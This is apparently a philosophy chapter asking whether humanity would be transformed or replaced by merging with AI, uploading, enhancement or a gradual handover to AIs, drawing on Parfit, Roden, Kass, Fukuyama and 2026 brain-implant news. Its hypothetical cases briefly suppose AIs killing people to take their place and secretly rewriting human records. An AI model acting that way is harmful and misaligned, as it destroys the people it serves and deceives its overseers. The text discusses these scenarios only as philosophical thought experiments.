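People who would accept Merger for their children but dread Slow Handover can justify the difference by how each future comes about. They see humanity as more like a tradition than a kind of body or a set of abilities. In their view, it continues as long as each stage grows out of the one before, however little the last stage resembles the first.

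A language can last through gradual change. In Italy, children learned Latin from their parents and passed it on with small changes, and after some centuries they were speaking Italian. In Cornwall, more and more children learned English instead of Cornish, and by about 1800 hardly anyone spoke Cornish day to day. Both changes were slow, and the families carried on in both places, but Latin turned into Italian while English replaced Cornish. Supporters of merger hope that humanity will change as Latin did. Gradual change does not guarantee that, so they need to explain what has to pass from each stage to the next.

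### What one generation passes to the next

Frick's case of generations that know nothing of each other suggests that having children is not enough for humanity to continue. Births continue without a gap, but nobody can finish what a grandparent began, or rebel against it. If Frick is right about this case, humanity's survival depends on people inheriting knowledge and projects as well as genes. But inheriting all of these may still not be enough, since Europeans inherited geometry from the ancient Greeks without becoming ancient Greeks.

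The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked why we care whether there are any heirs at all. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means the lives of other people after our own deaths, he borrowed a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but no one new will be born. Scheffler thought that many people would lose heart. A cancer researcher might see little point in work that would take fifty years, and even activities with no distant goal might seem hollow. Yet we carry on with our projects knowing that we will die ourselves. He concluded that, in some ways, the arrival of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

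Susan Wolf replied that people who knew they were the last could still find value in their lives. That seems right about friendship, music and much else in life, but less so about the fifty-year project. Mogensen describes the underlying puzzle in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, many of them horribly and too soon, and the main difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them.

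Slow Handover closely resembles Scheffler's story with AIs added, which raises the question of whether the AIs would restore the last people's purpose. A physicist might be content for AIs to finish the work, but the cancer researcher probably would not, because AIs do not get cancer. On Scheffler's argument, we therefore have a stake in successors who share enough of our life to need what we leave them. Merged people would at least start with our needs, though they might not keep them.

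### Leaving the human system

Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, offers a more exact criterion. He distinguishes narrow humanity, the species *Homo sapiens*, from wide humanity, the whole system of interdependent people, institutions and tools. He cares about the wide system because our inventions helped to make us. Dairy farming seems to have favoured genes that let adults digest milk, and early symbols may have favoured brains that were good at learning language. To do long division, we need numerals and a method that other people worked out.

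For Roden, anything belongs to the system he calls wide humanity if it depends on that system to keep functioning and contributes something in return. This includes mobile phones, farm animals and, as Roden accepts, toothbrushes. The system's descendants are whatever its parts produce by a technical process, and whatever those descendants produce in turn. An edited child, an upload and an AI could all be descendants. A descendant stops being human when technical changes let it function and reproduce outside the system, which Roden compares to an animal going feral.

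Roden calls such a descendant "posthuman", whether or not its capacities are greater than ours. A genius with an implant who still needed our hospitals and paid taxes would be human. In Roden's own example of people who might leave, people with linked brains begin to share a rich kind of thought that does not use language, and gradually lose the ability to put beliefs into sentences. They might then be unable to take part in our society, and we might be unable to take part in theirs. Roden adds that this separation could happen slowly compared with a human lifetime, and that some of them might keep a little of their ability to talk to us.

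One advantage of the criterion is that it explains why an AI that people built could still fail to be one of us. Another is that it doesn't depend on interbreeding. The philosopher Nicholas Agar had proposed that radically enhanced people become posthuman when they can no longer breed with other people. Roden answers that this test could mean little once laboratories routinely moved genes between species, and nothing for beings that do not reproduce sexually.

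Roden's definition is harder to apply when the whole system changes together. If everyone merges with machines at the same pace, no one is left outside for the merged people to separate from, so it is hard to say when anyone stopped being human. If half the population had stayed as it was, the same merged people might count as having left the system. Whether they were human would then depend on what other people did. Roden might reply that separation works this way, just as a regional dialect counts as a separate language partly because of how other people speak. But he also compares biological people to the vital organs of the present system, and his definition does not settle whether it would be the same system without them.

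### Four proposals

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and AI researcher at Google, gave the best-known version of the merger proposal in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Tiny machines would travel through the brain's blood vessels and link its nerve cells to computers. The machine part of each mind would then grow quickly while the biological part stayed much the same, until machines did nearly all the thinking. Kurzweil held that this civilisation would still be human, because ours is the species that tries to go beyond its limits. He still held this view in September 2026, when he said, "The whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers" (Oreskovic, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, 2026).

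That reason is weaker than the proposal. Someone content to tend the same garden for sixty years is as human as any explorer, and ambitious aliens would not be human. Kurzweil could give a better reason, which is that the machines would have grown out of us and merged with us one step at a time.

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman wrote that the merger had already begun. He argued that phones direct what we do, social media feeds determine how we feel and search engines determine what we think, while we in turn improve the algorithms. He gave no fixed order for the later steps, which he said might include electrodes in the brain. Most guesses he had heard in Silicon Valley put the merge between 2025 and 2075. He thought merging would be best for people because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and it would be safer to have "one team where all members care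 about the well-being of everyone else".

Altman's examples do not support the hope very well. He admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms wanted him to do, and that he had become extremely addicted to the internet before he made an effort to stop. He was describing a machine's influence over him, which few people would call being on its team.

Elon Musk wants a much closer connection between humans and AI. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, quotes Musk's 2017 remark that with a tight enough symbiosis "the AI wouldn’t be 'other'—it would be you". Musk compared the AI's relation to the cortex with the cortex's relation to the limbic system. The cortex is the brain's outer layer, which does much of our planning and speaking, and the limbic system is a set of deeper structures involved in emotion and memory. We each think of both as "me",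 and Musk would add AI as a third layer. He had in mind medical implants first and then implants for healthy people, which he guessed in the same interview were eight to ten years away.

The comparison to the cortex and limbic system explains why a merged person might not feel replaced. But those two parts of the brain grow and die together, and no company owns either. An AI layer might run on a company's servers, serve millions of other people at once and change overnight with an update. For the comparison to hold, it would have to become part of a person's life in a way that current AI services are not.

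The most recent of the four proposals comes from D. Scott Phoenix, who founded the AI company Vicarious and is now a venture capitalist. In *Why Humans Should Merge with AI*, a TED talk given in Vancouver on 14 April, Phoenix (2026) described tools moving steadily closer to us, with computers going from separate buildings to our pockets, wrists and faces, and implants coming next. He expects the number of connections in an implant to rise from about 1,000 to perhaps a million, which might let people learn a language in an afternoon or share memories. He said that if we remain apart from AI, it is "a replacement: one that gets better and cheaper every week" (quoted in TED's *Bold ideas, big stakes*, 2026).

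Phoenix thinks people would remain as parts of a larger whole. His model is an event about two billion years ago, when one cell took in a smaller one whose descendants became mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy. He concludes that we should "eat the AI", which assumes that we would be the larger cell. Mitochondria have lost most of the genes their free-living ancestors had and can't live on their own. They survive in nearly every complex living thing, but most people would not consider a merger successful if it left humans in that position.

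Altman and Phoenix both argue that we should merge because a separate AI would defeat us. Even if they are right, this gives us a reason to try merging but doesn't show that humanity would survive it. A struggling company may agree to a takeover to avoid bankruptcy, but whether it still exists afterwards depends on the terms. Susan Schneider, a philosopher who directs a centre on AI and the mind at Florida Atlantic University, called the idea that we must merge to survive "very twisted" (McHugh, 2026, *Silicon Valley Wants to Put a Chip in Your Brain*). She wants people to develop AI in a way that protects privacy and helps humans flourish. Altman said in 2017 that superhuman AI "probably cannot be stopped". If people could slow it down or keep it as a tool, much of the case for merging would disappear.

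### What brain-computer interfaces could do in 2026

Brain implants have produced real medical results, which are impressive even apart from the idea of merger. On 28 January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years, became the first person to receive an implant from Musk's company Neuralink. *The Merge*, Vance's profile for *Life* magazine, describes how a surgeon removed a circle of skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that plans movement. Arbaugh had previously operated a screen with a stick in his mouth. Now he can send messages and play chess by thinking about where the cursor should go.

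Neuralink's brain implant is still experimental. By November 2026 the company had worked with more than 30 participants. One of them, Bradford Smith, has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, and types using only brain signals. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the company said that month that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that a regulator can use to decide whether to approve a device.

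Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Brain implant rivalry*, list Precision Neuroscience, Paradromics and Synchron among Neuralink's rivals in testing brain implants, some of them for people who have lost the ability to speak. In the spring of 2026, China's regulator approved an implant designed to restore hand movement after spinal cord injuries, which may be the world's first commercial approval of an implanted interface. Bettelheim and Owens also note that many implants fail within their first year.

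None of this is merger in the strict sense. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but the implant only passes on Arbaugh's instructions, and he chooses his own chess moves. Evidence of a merged mind would have to show a single train of thought running through both the brain and the machine, and moving a cursor with an implant doesn't show that.

Investors are nevertheless paying for more ambitious work. On 15 January 2026 OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, an interface company that Altman helped to found. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) treats his talk of merging as a sales pitch for the company. The timing gives this reading some support, but Altman published his essay more than eight years before the deal, and he could both believe in the idea and profit from it.

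Kurzweil joined Subsense as an adviser in September 2026. The company plans to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap, so that they can read or stimulate nerve cells without surgery. It has raised $27 million. Oreskovic reports that the company was still doing laboratory work, including experiments on mice, and that the cap shown at the announcement did not work.

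A company called Conduit is trying to turn thoughts into text without a brain implant. Its researchers record people's brain activity while they write, then train a model to predict text with a similar meaning. Bashkansky, who left OpenAI in July 2026 to join Conduit, reports that the similarity rises by the same amount each time the hours of data double. This trend is promising, but it doesn't show how often the model gets a thought right. Bashkansky compares the brain signal to a poor GPS reading that becomes useful once you also have a map. The map here is a language model's predictions of what someone might want to say, so some of the text may come from the language model rather than the person's brain.

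Bashkansky expects such headbands to be in everyday use by 2027, and AI to feel like "another limb" by 2035. The 2035 forecast depends on sending information into the brain as well as reading it out, and Conduit has not begun to send any in.

The eight to ten years in Musk's guess are almost over, and Neuralink's implant is still an experimental device for people with severe disabilities. In July 2026 he forecast that humans would lose control within ten years. He could reconcile this with his earlier hopes if symbiosis arrived within those ten years, since an AI that "would be you" would not have taken control from you. But progress with implants so far gives little reason to count on that.

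### Whether everyone could come along

Torres doubts that any of these plans would preserve humanity. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not replace them. Torres compares this with Altman's earlier enthusiasm for uploading our brains to the cloud, and points out that Altman has signed up with Nectome, a company that offers to preserve brains for uploading. Torres would classify uploaded people as a new species, "digital posthumans".

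Someone who thinks humanity continues through an unbroken history can agree that the descendants of a gradual merger would be very different from us, but deny that this settles whether humanity has continued. Italian developed gradually from Latin, even though it is different enough to need its own name and dictionaries. The objection is stronger against uploading all at once than against a change over many generations, because it is less obvious that anyone would be left after uploading to continue the history.

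Torres's other objection is harder for supporters of gradual merger to answer. Someone will own the computers that run digital minds, and Torres is certain that the billionaires who own them would never give everyone else access. If so, only a small group would merge. That group might then be able to do without the rest of humanity, which is what Roden means by leaving the human system.

Phoenix agrees that this would be a failure. He told his audience that people must hold together, and compared a part that forgets the whole to a cancer cell. He and Torres disagree about what is likely. Phoenix expects competition at work to spread implants, because a colleague will get one first and you will hold out only for a while, "the way you did with the smartphone". Smartphones did spread far beyond the rich, so Torres seems too certain. But a phone doesn't require brain surgery, and it isn't clear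 that people who accept an implant only to keep their jobs are holding together in the way Phoenix says they must.

### The five cases

Edited Descent is the easiest case for this view. For 500 generations, parents raise every child, teach them what they know and pass on their projects. Each generation could understand its parents, even though the last might not understand us. Humanity would be in trouble only if some families edited their children, others did not, and the two groups drifted apart.

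On this view, merger preserves humanity if everyone takes part and each addition becomes part of a life already under way. Its holders need not worry about the moment when people drop the biological part, as long as that part was doing very little by then. They should worry more about the earlier stages. If the machine parts arrived with aims of their own and overrode the brain, the change would be more like English replacing Cornish, but inside each person's head.

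Sudden Replacement ends humanity. People built the AIs, so the AIs' history leads back to us, but they do not continue our history by killing us and taking our place. By Roden's criterion, they left the human system as soon as they could run the power stations and make more of themselves without us, which may have happened before they killed anyone.

People who hold the view disagree about Slow Handover, in which AIs could grow up among us over 300 years, learn our trades, look after the last old people and remember them afterwards. If passing on knowledge and projects is enough for humanity to continue, then it continues in Slow Handover, and people who hold the view have no reason to prefer Merger. Anyone who thinks humanity ends in Slow Handover must hold that the people themselves, or children they raised, have to be part of what continues. That requirement would explain the preference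 for Merger, but humanity's survival would then depend partly on whether individuals survive having their brains replaced.

Mass Upload raises the opposite difficulty. The change takes only a year, but the uploads could return to their jobs and marriages the following week, argue about the same politics and finish the books they were reading. Their society would be closer to ours than anything at the end of Edited Descent. Someone who cares about an unbroken history could therefore accept Mass Upload, if the uploads are the same people who were scanned. Someone who rejects it only because it is so quick needs to explain why the same change would have preserved humanity if it had taken a century.

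## The view that no deep fact separates transformation from replacement

It may be impossible to explain why uploading everyone would end humanity if it took a year but preserve it if it took a century. Perhaps the two futures differ only in how long the change takes, and no further fact makes one of them survival and the other extinction. People who hold the fourth view think many disputes about transformation and replacement are like this, and that once we know the ordinary facts, we only have to choose what to call the outcome. Their argument comes from work on what makes someone the same person over time.

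### People, nations and clubs

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) defended reductionism about identity, the view that a person's persistence consists only in more basic facts about a brain, a body and a series of connected thoughts, experiences and actions. This conflicts with what most of us feel, which is that being ourselves involves more than having a certain brain and certain memories. Parfit's opponents believe in a further fact, such as a soul, which could be present or absent whatever the other facts were.

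Parfit accepted that souls might have existed. Suppose a Japanese woman seemed to remember life as a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age. She told archaeologists where she had buried a bracelet, and they found it there in undisturbed ground. If most people could do the same, we would have reason to think that something other than the brain carries memories from one life to the next. We have no such evidence, and plenty of evidence that memory depends on the brain.

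Nearly everyone is a reductionist about nations. France exists, but only because its citizens live together in certain ways on its territory. Parfit gives the smaller example of a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old rules said how to revive the club, we could look up whether this is the same club. If they didn't, and no law or custom decides the matter, the question has no answer, but we aren't missing any facts, since we know who met, when, and under what rules. Parfit calls such a question empty because its possible answers only describe the same events in different ways.

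Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, had already made this point about the Norman Conquest. It may be unclear whether the English nation survived 1066, but once we know how far its people and political system continued, "There is nothing left to know."

### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit holds that the facts that matter most in a person's case are psychological. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. It comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when there are at least half as many links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. You probably remember little of an ordinary week twenty years ago, so you are not strongly connected to yourself then. But you are continuous with that earlier self, because you are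 strongly connected to yourself yesterday, as you were then to yourself the day before, and so on back through the twenty years.

If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Strong connectedness doesn't carry over in this way, so only continuity can make someone the same person throughout a life. But we care about more than continuity. Most people would be horrified to learn that two days from now they would remember only tomorrow's experiences, even though continuity would be unbroken.

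### From you to Greta Garbo

Parfit argued that questions about people can be empty too, using a long series of imaginary operations he called the Combined Spectrum. In the first, surgeons do nothing. In the next, they replace a few of your cells with cells modelled on those of the film star Greta Garbo at 30, so that you lose a few memories, gain a few of hers and start to enjoy acting. Each operation goes slightly further than the one before, until in the last they destroy your brain and body and build a copy of Garbo out of new matter.

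You survive the first operation and clearly do not survive the last. Anyone who thinks there is always a yes or no answer to whether you survive must therefore believe that, somewhere in the row of operations, a difference of a few cells and a memory or two decides it. Nobody could ever find that point, even by asking the patients, because their beliefs about who they were would not show who they were. Parfit found it easier to accept that "Will I survive?" has no answer in the middle of the row.

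We readily accept this about heaps of sand. If someone removes the grains one at a time, no single removal turns the heap into something else. It is much harder to accept about ourselves, because if somebody will wake up in pain tomorrow, it seems that I must either feel that pain or not.

### One person becomes two

In another of Parfit's cases, he is an identical triplet. His body is dying, and so are his brothers' brains. Surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body, and we are to assume that either half can do everything the whole brain did. Two people wake up with his memories and character, and each believes he is Parfit.

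People have survived the loss of half their brain, so he would presumably have survived if only one of the transplants had worked. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" Yet the two patients might move to opposite ends of the Earth and forget each other, so they are not one person. Neither has a better claim to be the original, and Parfit thinks it best to say that neither is. He compares the case with the French Socialist Party, which split in 1881. We could know exactly what happened without deciding whether the old party had ended or carried on as one of the new ones.

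Parfit also thinks that dividing would be about as good as ordinary survival. He defines personal identity as PI = R + U, where R is psychological connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, and U is R's holding between him and only one future person. If he divides, he keeps R but loses U. He argues that U can't be worth much, because his relation to the first patient is the same whether or not a second transplant also works. He concludes that most of the value of survival must come from R, and that identity is not what matters.

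Critics have especially attacked this last step. Gustafsson (2017), in *The unimportance of being any future person*, argues that it fails to refute Parfit's target, the claim that what matters in surviving to some future time is being the same person as someone alive then. Gustafsson offers a repaired version of the argument. *Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival* argues that the unimportance of identity does not follow from reductionism, and depends on an unstated theory that is generous about which material things exist. Someone could therefore accept that no deep fact underlies identity and still care about identity.

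### From people to humanity

Parfit used nations, which few people find mysterious, to make a surprising claim about persons more believable. Humanity is much more like a nation than like a person, so the argument should be easier to accept about humanity. It goes as follows:

1. Humanity exists only because people exist and are related in certain ways, for example as parents and children, teachers and pupils, or citizens of the same country.
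2. Humanity therefore lasts only because relations like these link earlier people to later beings.
3. These relations come in degrees, and some can hold without others.
4. In some futures, enough of them hold and enough fail that our idea of humanity gives no verdict, and no further fact supplies one.
5. In those futures, "Was humanity transformed or replaced?" is an empty question.

The fourth step needs the most support, which can come from a row of cases like the Garbo operations. Each case is a version of the year 2500. At one end of the row, everyone is much like us. In each version after that, everyone's body contains slightly more machinery and everyone has inherited slightly less of our culture. At the far end there are only machines, which make paperclips and have no record of us. Humanity exists at the near end and not at the far end, but it is hard to believe that one more gram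 of metal or one forgotten song could determine whether humanity exists.

A religious believer could resist this. If God gives a soul to every human child and to nothing else, humanity might last exactly as long as there are beings with such souls, however vague everything else became. Oderberg counts any rational animal as human, which might also give a sharp answer, although rationality and being an animal could both fade gradually. Without such a fact, the fourth step seems right.

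The argument also doesn't depend on a claim that Parfit, its originator, later withdrew. In his 1984 book, he held that we could describe reality completely without saying that people exist, but in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* he called this a mistake. The argument about humanity can mention people, provided it doesn't assume that humanity has or hasn't survived.

### Slow Handover, relation by relation

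People who care about an unbroken history disagree about Slow Handover, in which AIs inherit after people gradually stop having children. To see whether they disagree about a fact, we need more details of the case, so the table supplies invented ones. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, held that a nation's survival consists in demographic, territorial, cultural and political continuities. The table divides these more finely and adds consciousness.

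| Relation to us | After 150 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | Half the population have human parents | Nobody has human parents |
| Upbringing | People raise most new AIs | AIs that people raised bring up the new ones |
| Territory | The same cities | The same cities |
| Language | Our languages, with new words | The same languages, much changed |
| Institutions | People and AIs sit in the same parliaments and courts | Only AIs sit in them |
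| Projects | People and AIs work together on physics, music and medicine | AIs continue the physics and music but have dropped cancer research |
| Memory | Nearly everyone knows some people | Older AIs remember people, and the rest can read about them |
| Consciousness | People and AIs are both conscious | The AIs are conscious |

Suppose two historians of these 300 years agree on every row of the table, but one calls her book *The End of Humanity* and the other calls his *Humanity's Second Age*. A new archive might show that the last people had badly wanted children, or that the AIs had secretly rewritten our records. Either discovery would be important, but it would correct the table or add a row. Once the table was complete and correct, the historians would have no further facts to look for. They could still argue about which title was less misleading, as people argue about whether the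 Byzantine Empire was still Rome.

The historians could not treat consciousness in the same way. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, imagines a creature very unlike us that wriggles after an injury, and finds it incredible that "in great pain" and "feels nothing" could be two descriptions of one state. If the historians disagreed about whether the AIs were conscious, at least one of them would be wrong about the world, and reductionism would not make it any easier to tell who.

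An empty question can still have better and worse answers. Parfit thinks there is a best description of his division, and a reductionist can likewise say that "replaced" is plainly the better word for Sudden Replacement. Merger and Mass Upload are harder to judge, because a full list of the relations would include whether the people at the end are the same people as at the start. Someone who is a reductionist about humanity but believes that each person has a soul would still face a real question about every upload. Reductionism about people also raises a problem for anyone who hopes to upload, which Weir develops into a dilemma in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*.

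### Where the comparison with a person breaks down

Unlike a person, humanity has no single stream of memory. No one alive remembers 1850, and we know about it only from records and teachers. Nor does humanity feel pain as a single subject, so there is no future pain that must be either its own or someone else's. This makes it easier to accept that questions about humanity's survival can be empty. But it also means that Parfit's account of what matters does not apply to humanity. He thought that connectedness and continuity matter because they give each of us reason for special concern about our own future, and humanity has no such concern about itself. If its links with its successors matter, they must matter for other reasons, perhaps because people now alive are attached to humanity or want someone to finish their work.

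People die and others take their place anyway, so whether Slow Handover is a replacement must depend on who comes next. People, unlike brain cells, also have lives of their own to lose. Killing everyone would be a terrible crime even if we were persuaded that humanity had survived it.

Parfit compared the successive stages of a person's life with successive generations, but warned that two relations can have the same form without being morally equivalent. We may think a man deserves punishment for what he did in his youth without thinking he deserves it for what his parents did.

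The comparison between a person and humanity is weakest in cases of division. Suppose half of humanity uploads, the other half edits its children, and the two never meet again. Two groups can form a larger group, even though two people can't be one person. The peoples of the Americas and Eurasia lived apart for thousands of years, and humanity included them all. If each half would have counted as humanity without the other, we can say that humanity now has two branches. The division case therefore does little to show that humanity's identity doesn't matter.

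### Whether the line still matters

One response is to care only about the underlying relations and treat replacement as a matter of degree. Parfit took this approach to people. If hypnosis removed your laziness, fear of flying and nicotine addiction, you would be less connected to your earlier self and probably glad. Losing everything you valued might be nearly as bad as death. In his most extreme case, people reproduce by splitting in two, like amoebae. The first, Eve, is fully connected to the two people she becomes. The fiftieth person in a line descending from Eve, Quinquagesima, is still continuous with her but may have none of the memories, ambitions or traits that distinguished her.

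The people at the end of Edited Descent are 500 generations from us, and may share even less with us. On this approach, we don't have to say that humanity either survived or ended. We can say that it faded, and ask how much of what we cared about was left after 50 generations or after 300.

Besides reductionism, this requires the principle that when one fact consists only in others, only those others can matter. It also requires some way of weighing the relations, since one future might keep our bodies and lose our music while another did the reverse. Parfit admitted that there is no exact answer even about how much connectedness matters compared with continuity. Disagreements about the weights would bring back the other three views of humanity, as views about whether to care most about bodies, abilities or an unbroken history. That may be a better way to understand those views, because the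 argument would then be about what is worth keeping rather than what humanity really is.

The approach also has the awkward consequence that humanity may have partly replaced itself several times since the Stone Age without anyone mourning, because ordinary history weakens connectedness too. The equivalent for nations didn't trouble Parfit, who noted that we sometimes speak of Anglo-Saxon, medieval and post-imperial England as if they were successive nations.

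Mark Johnston (1992), in *Reasons and reductionism*, replied that ordinary concerns don't need a deep fact to support them. If our practical concerns withstand criticism, the boundaries that go with them are "as 'deep' as anything ever gets". Parfit argues that survival can't matter much if the facts it consists in don't matter in themselves. Johnston reverses this argument, reasoning that because our survival matters, the facts it consists in matter too. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, uses pain to show how natural this reasoning can be. Suppose we discovered that pain is the firing of one type of nerve fibre, and that a similar but slightly thicker type doesn't produce it. We would then think the thickness of a fibre mattered, even though it seems trivial in itself.

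Johnston also objected that Parfit's reasoning would prove that nothing matters, since everything consists in particles and no particle matters in itself. Parfit answered that he meant a closer relation than consisting in particles. If you know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and learn that there is a copse there, you have learned only a word. He thought "I survived" adds as little to the facts about brains and memories. By contrast, no one could understand a person just from facts about particles and a knowledge of language. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* sides with Johnston. It cites Johnston's later reply that reductionism about people can't be a truth about words, because Parfit rejected souls partly for lack of evidence. It also defends a more radical Buddhist reductionism, on which people are useful fictions.

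Parfit's answer is more convincing about humanity. Few people need evidence to accept that humanity has no soul over and above the people in it, so "humanity survived" seems to be the same kind of claim as "there is a copse". Still, Johnston seems right about attachment. Just as a painting can be precious when its paint and canvas are not, humanity's history may be precious as a whole even if no single row of the table is. People who love humanity need not love it less once they know what it consists in. But Johnston's reply can't settle doubtful cases such as Slow Handover, where two people who both want humanity to last may disagree about whether it has. It also protects only concerns that withstand criticism, so anyone who uses it to defend loyalty to humanity must still answer Singer.

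A dividing line can be useful even if it marks no deep difference. Parfit imagines someone who keeps replacing parts of an audio system. For legal purposes, we might rule that it remains the same system if the new parts cost less than half its original price, or that people survive if surgeons replace less than half of their bodies. He called these "mere decisions" and thought it irrational to regard a case just inside such a line as ordinary survival and a case just outside it as death.

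Mere decisions can have large effects, though. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia kept the Soviet seat at the United Nations. Serbia and Montenegro claimed Yugoslavia's seat in the same way, but in 1992 the General Assembly told them to apply as a new member. The law also often sets a fixed date for a gradual change, because courts need a rule they can apply. Parfit suggested that convicts may deserve less punishment when little connects them with their earlier, criminal selves. This would be one reason for statutes of limitations, which bar prosecution after a set number of years.

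Where to draw the line between transforming and replacing humanity would depend on what the line is for. A treaty against replacing humanity would have to specify what it forbids, and a charity that exists to benefit humanity would have to know whether it may spend its money on uploads. The two might reasonably draw different lines. The treaty could forbid changes well short of the doubtful cases, because they might be irreversible, while the charity could count doubtful cases as part of humanity. Someone would also need the authority to decide. If people voted before Mass Upload and the uploads voted again afterwards, the results might well differ, and no further fact about humanity would settle which vote to respect.

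## Whether enhancement would destroy human nature or dignity

Bioconservatives think we should refuse radical enhancement, long before the doubtful cases arrive, because it threatens something valuable in human nature. They disagree about what that is. For Leon Kass it is a life with limits, and for Francis Fukuyama it is the basis of equal rights. Jürgen Habermas worries about people's authorship of their own lives, and Michael Sandel about our willingness to accept what we did not choose. A good reply to one of them can therefore leave the others' objections unanswered.

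### Kass on repugnance and limits

Kass, who trained as a doctor and biochemist and chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, argued from repugnance in a 1997 essay on human cloning. Most people are revolted by incest or by eating human flesh, even if they can't say exactly why these are wrong. Kass thought that such revulsion sometimes expresses a wisdom we can't put into words, and concluded that people's revulsion at cloning gives us reason to reject it. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. This is a large concession, because many people once felt the same disgust at marriages between black and white people. Without some other way to tell wise disgust from prejudice, repugnance is only a reason to look more closely.

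His other argument is about limits. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, Kass (2003) praises biomedical science and then considers the usual objections to enhancement. He thinks those about safety and fairness miss the main point. Someone who complains that the poor will have no access to a dehumanising technology is like a diner who says, "The food is contaminated, but why are my portions so small?" Kass would think something was wrong if a woman said she loved him only because she had taken "erotogenin", an imaginary drug that perfectly mimics falling in love, even if the drug were safe and free to everyone.

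Kass argues that much of what is best in human life depends on need, effort and the knowledge that we will die. People who improve through practice can see how their efforts led to the result, but someone who takes a pill just finds that they have changed. In his 2001 First Things essay *L’Chaim and Its Limits*, he also argued that mortality gives us a reason to take life seriously. Because enhancement aims to remove need, effort and death, he concludes that we would be worse off if it succeeded. In a 2002 book, he predicted that people who mastered their own nature would end up like contented cows.

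*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies to Kass that nature's gifts include cancer and dementia, and that human nature includes a readiness to torture and kill. This is right, but Kass was never defending everything natural. Bostrom has a better reply to Kass's favourite example, Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Its rulers deliberately stunt most people's minds and train them not to want independence, which makes them less capable than we are and is therefore the opposite of enhancement.

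Kass could answer that dehumanisation doesn't require a tyrant. He asks whether we would want to live in Huxley's world even as members of its privileged caste, and warns that an elite can dehumanise itself. Bostrom accepts that some people might turn themselves into degraded posthumans, but says that some people already live unworthy lives, and that we try to persuade them instead of taking away their right to choose. That seems the right answer to Kass's prediction that decline is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about what most people would choose if contentment were easy to get.

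Kass also argues that it is hard to allow treatment while forbidding enhancement. Suppose doctors give growth hormone to a man with a genetic form of dwarfism but not to a man who is very short and unhappy about it. If they later bring all short people up to average height, the people who used to be average will be short and can ask for the hormone too. Kass concludes that we should ask which uses of biotechnology are good instead of arguing about which ones count as enhancement.

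### Fukuyama on Factor X

Fukuyama, a political scientist, is more worried about politics than about pills. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he asks what remains of a person once we ignore accidental features such as skin colour, looks and social class. He calls it "Factor X". He does not identify it with reason, language, moral choice or consciousness, and says that it is all of these and more, combined in a human whole. His argument is roughly this:

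1. Everyone has an equal claim to basic respect because everyone has Factor X.
2. Factor X depends on the genes that human beings typically share.
3. Genetic enhancement could change Factor X, or leave some people without it.
4. So enhancement could destroy the basis of equal rights.

Bostrom replies that dignity can mean either moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, or excellence or nobility, which people have in very different amounts. He sees no reason why posthumans could not have both. He thinks Fukuyama imagines moral respect as something in fixed supply, so that if newcomers get some, infants or disabled people must lose theirs. Yet Western societies extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property without taking it from anyone else.

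This answers the fear that there is not enough respect for everyone, but it does not explain what equal respect is based on. If it is based on some ability, posthumans might have more of that ability and claim a higher status. If it is based on being human, they might have no claim to equal respect at all. Fukuyama was right that liberal democracies need to settle this, but he calls the basis "Factor X" without saying what it is.

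Dignity can also mean excellence. In The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom*, Charles Rubin discusses the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who used "dignity" for a quality that fills us with awe and makes us want to bow. Rubin argues that more power gives us no reason to expect more of this dignity, and may even suggest we would have less. This is plausible, since a frail woman who faces death calmly can have more of it than an Olympic champion. But posthumans might face their troubles calmly too, so Rubin's point shows only that greater capacities do not guarantee dignity.

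Fukuyama added in 2004 that our good and bad traits are connected. He thought that without aggression we could not defend ourselves, and without jealousy we would not feel love. Parents who edited out the bad traits might therefore lose good ones without meaning to. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, who discussed these arguments in a 2009 article and in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), thinks this greatly exaggerates how closely our traits depend on each other. If every part of an organism depended on every other part, evolution could hardly have changed one without ruining the rest. Some good traits may depend on bad ones, but we would have to find out which ones case by case. Since human nature contains both good and bad, changing it need not destroy the good.

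Buchanan also considers a subtler worry, that our nature is our only standard for judging what is good, so if we changed it we would have no standard left. He answers that changing our nature might change what is good for us without taking away our ability to judge. People who never needed sleep would have no use for a quiet bedroom, but they could still tell a good life from a bad one. This answer holds as long as the change doesn't affect the ability to reason about values, so an edit that damaged that ability would be much more dangerous than one that removed the need for sleep.

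### Whether biology supplies a fixed human nature

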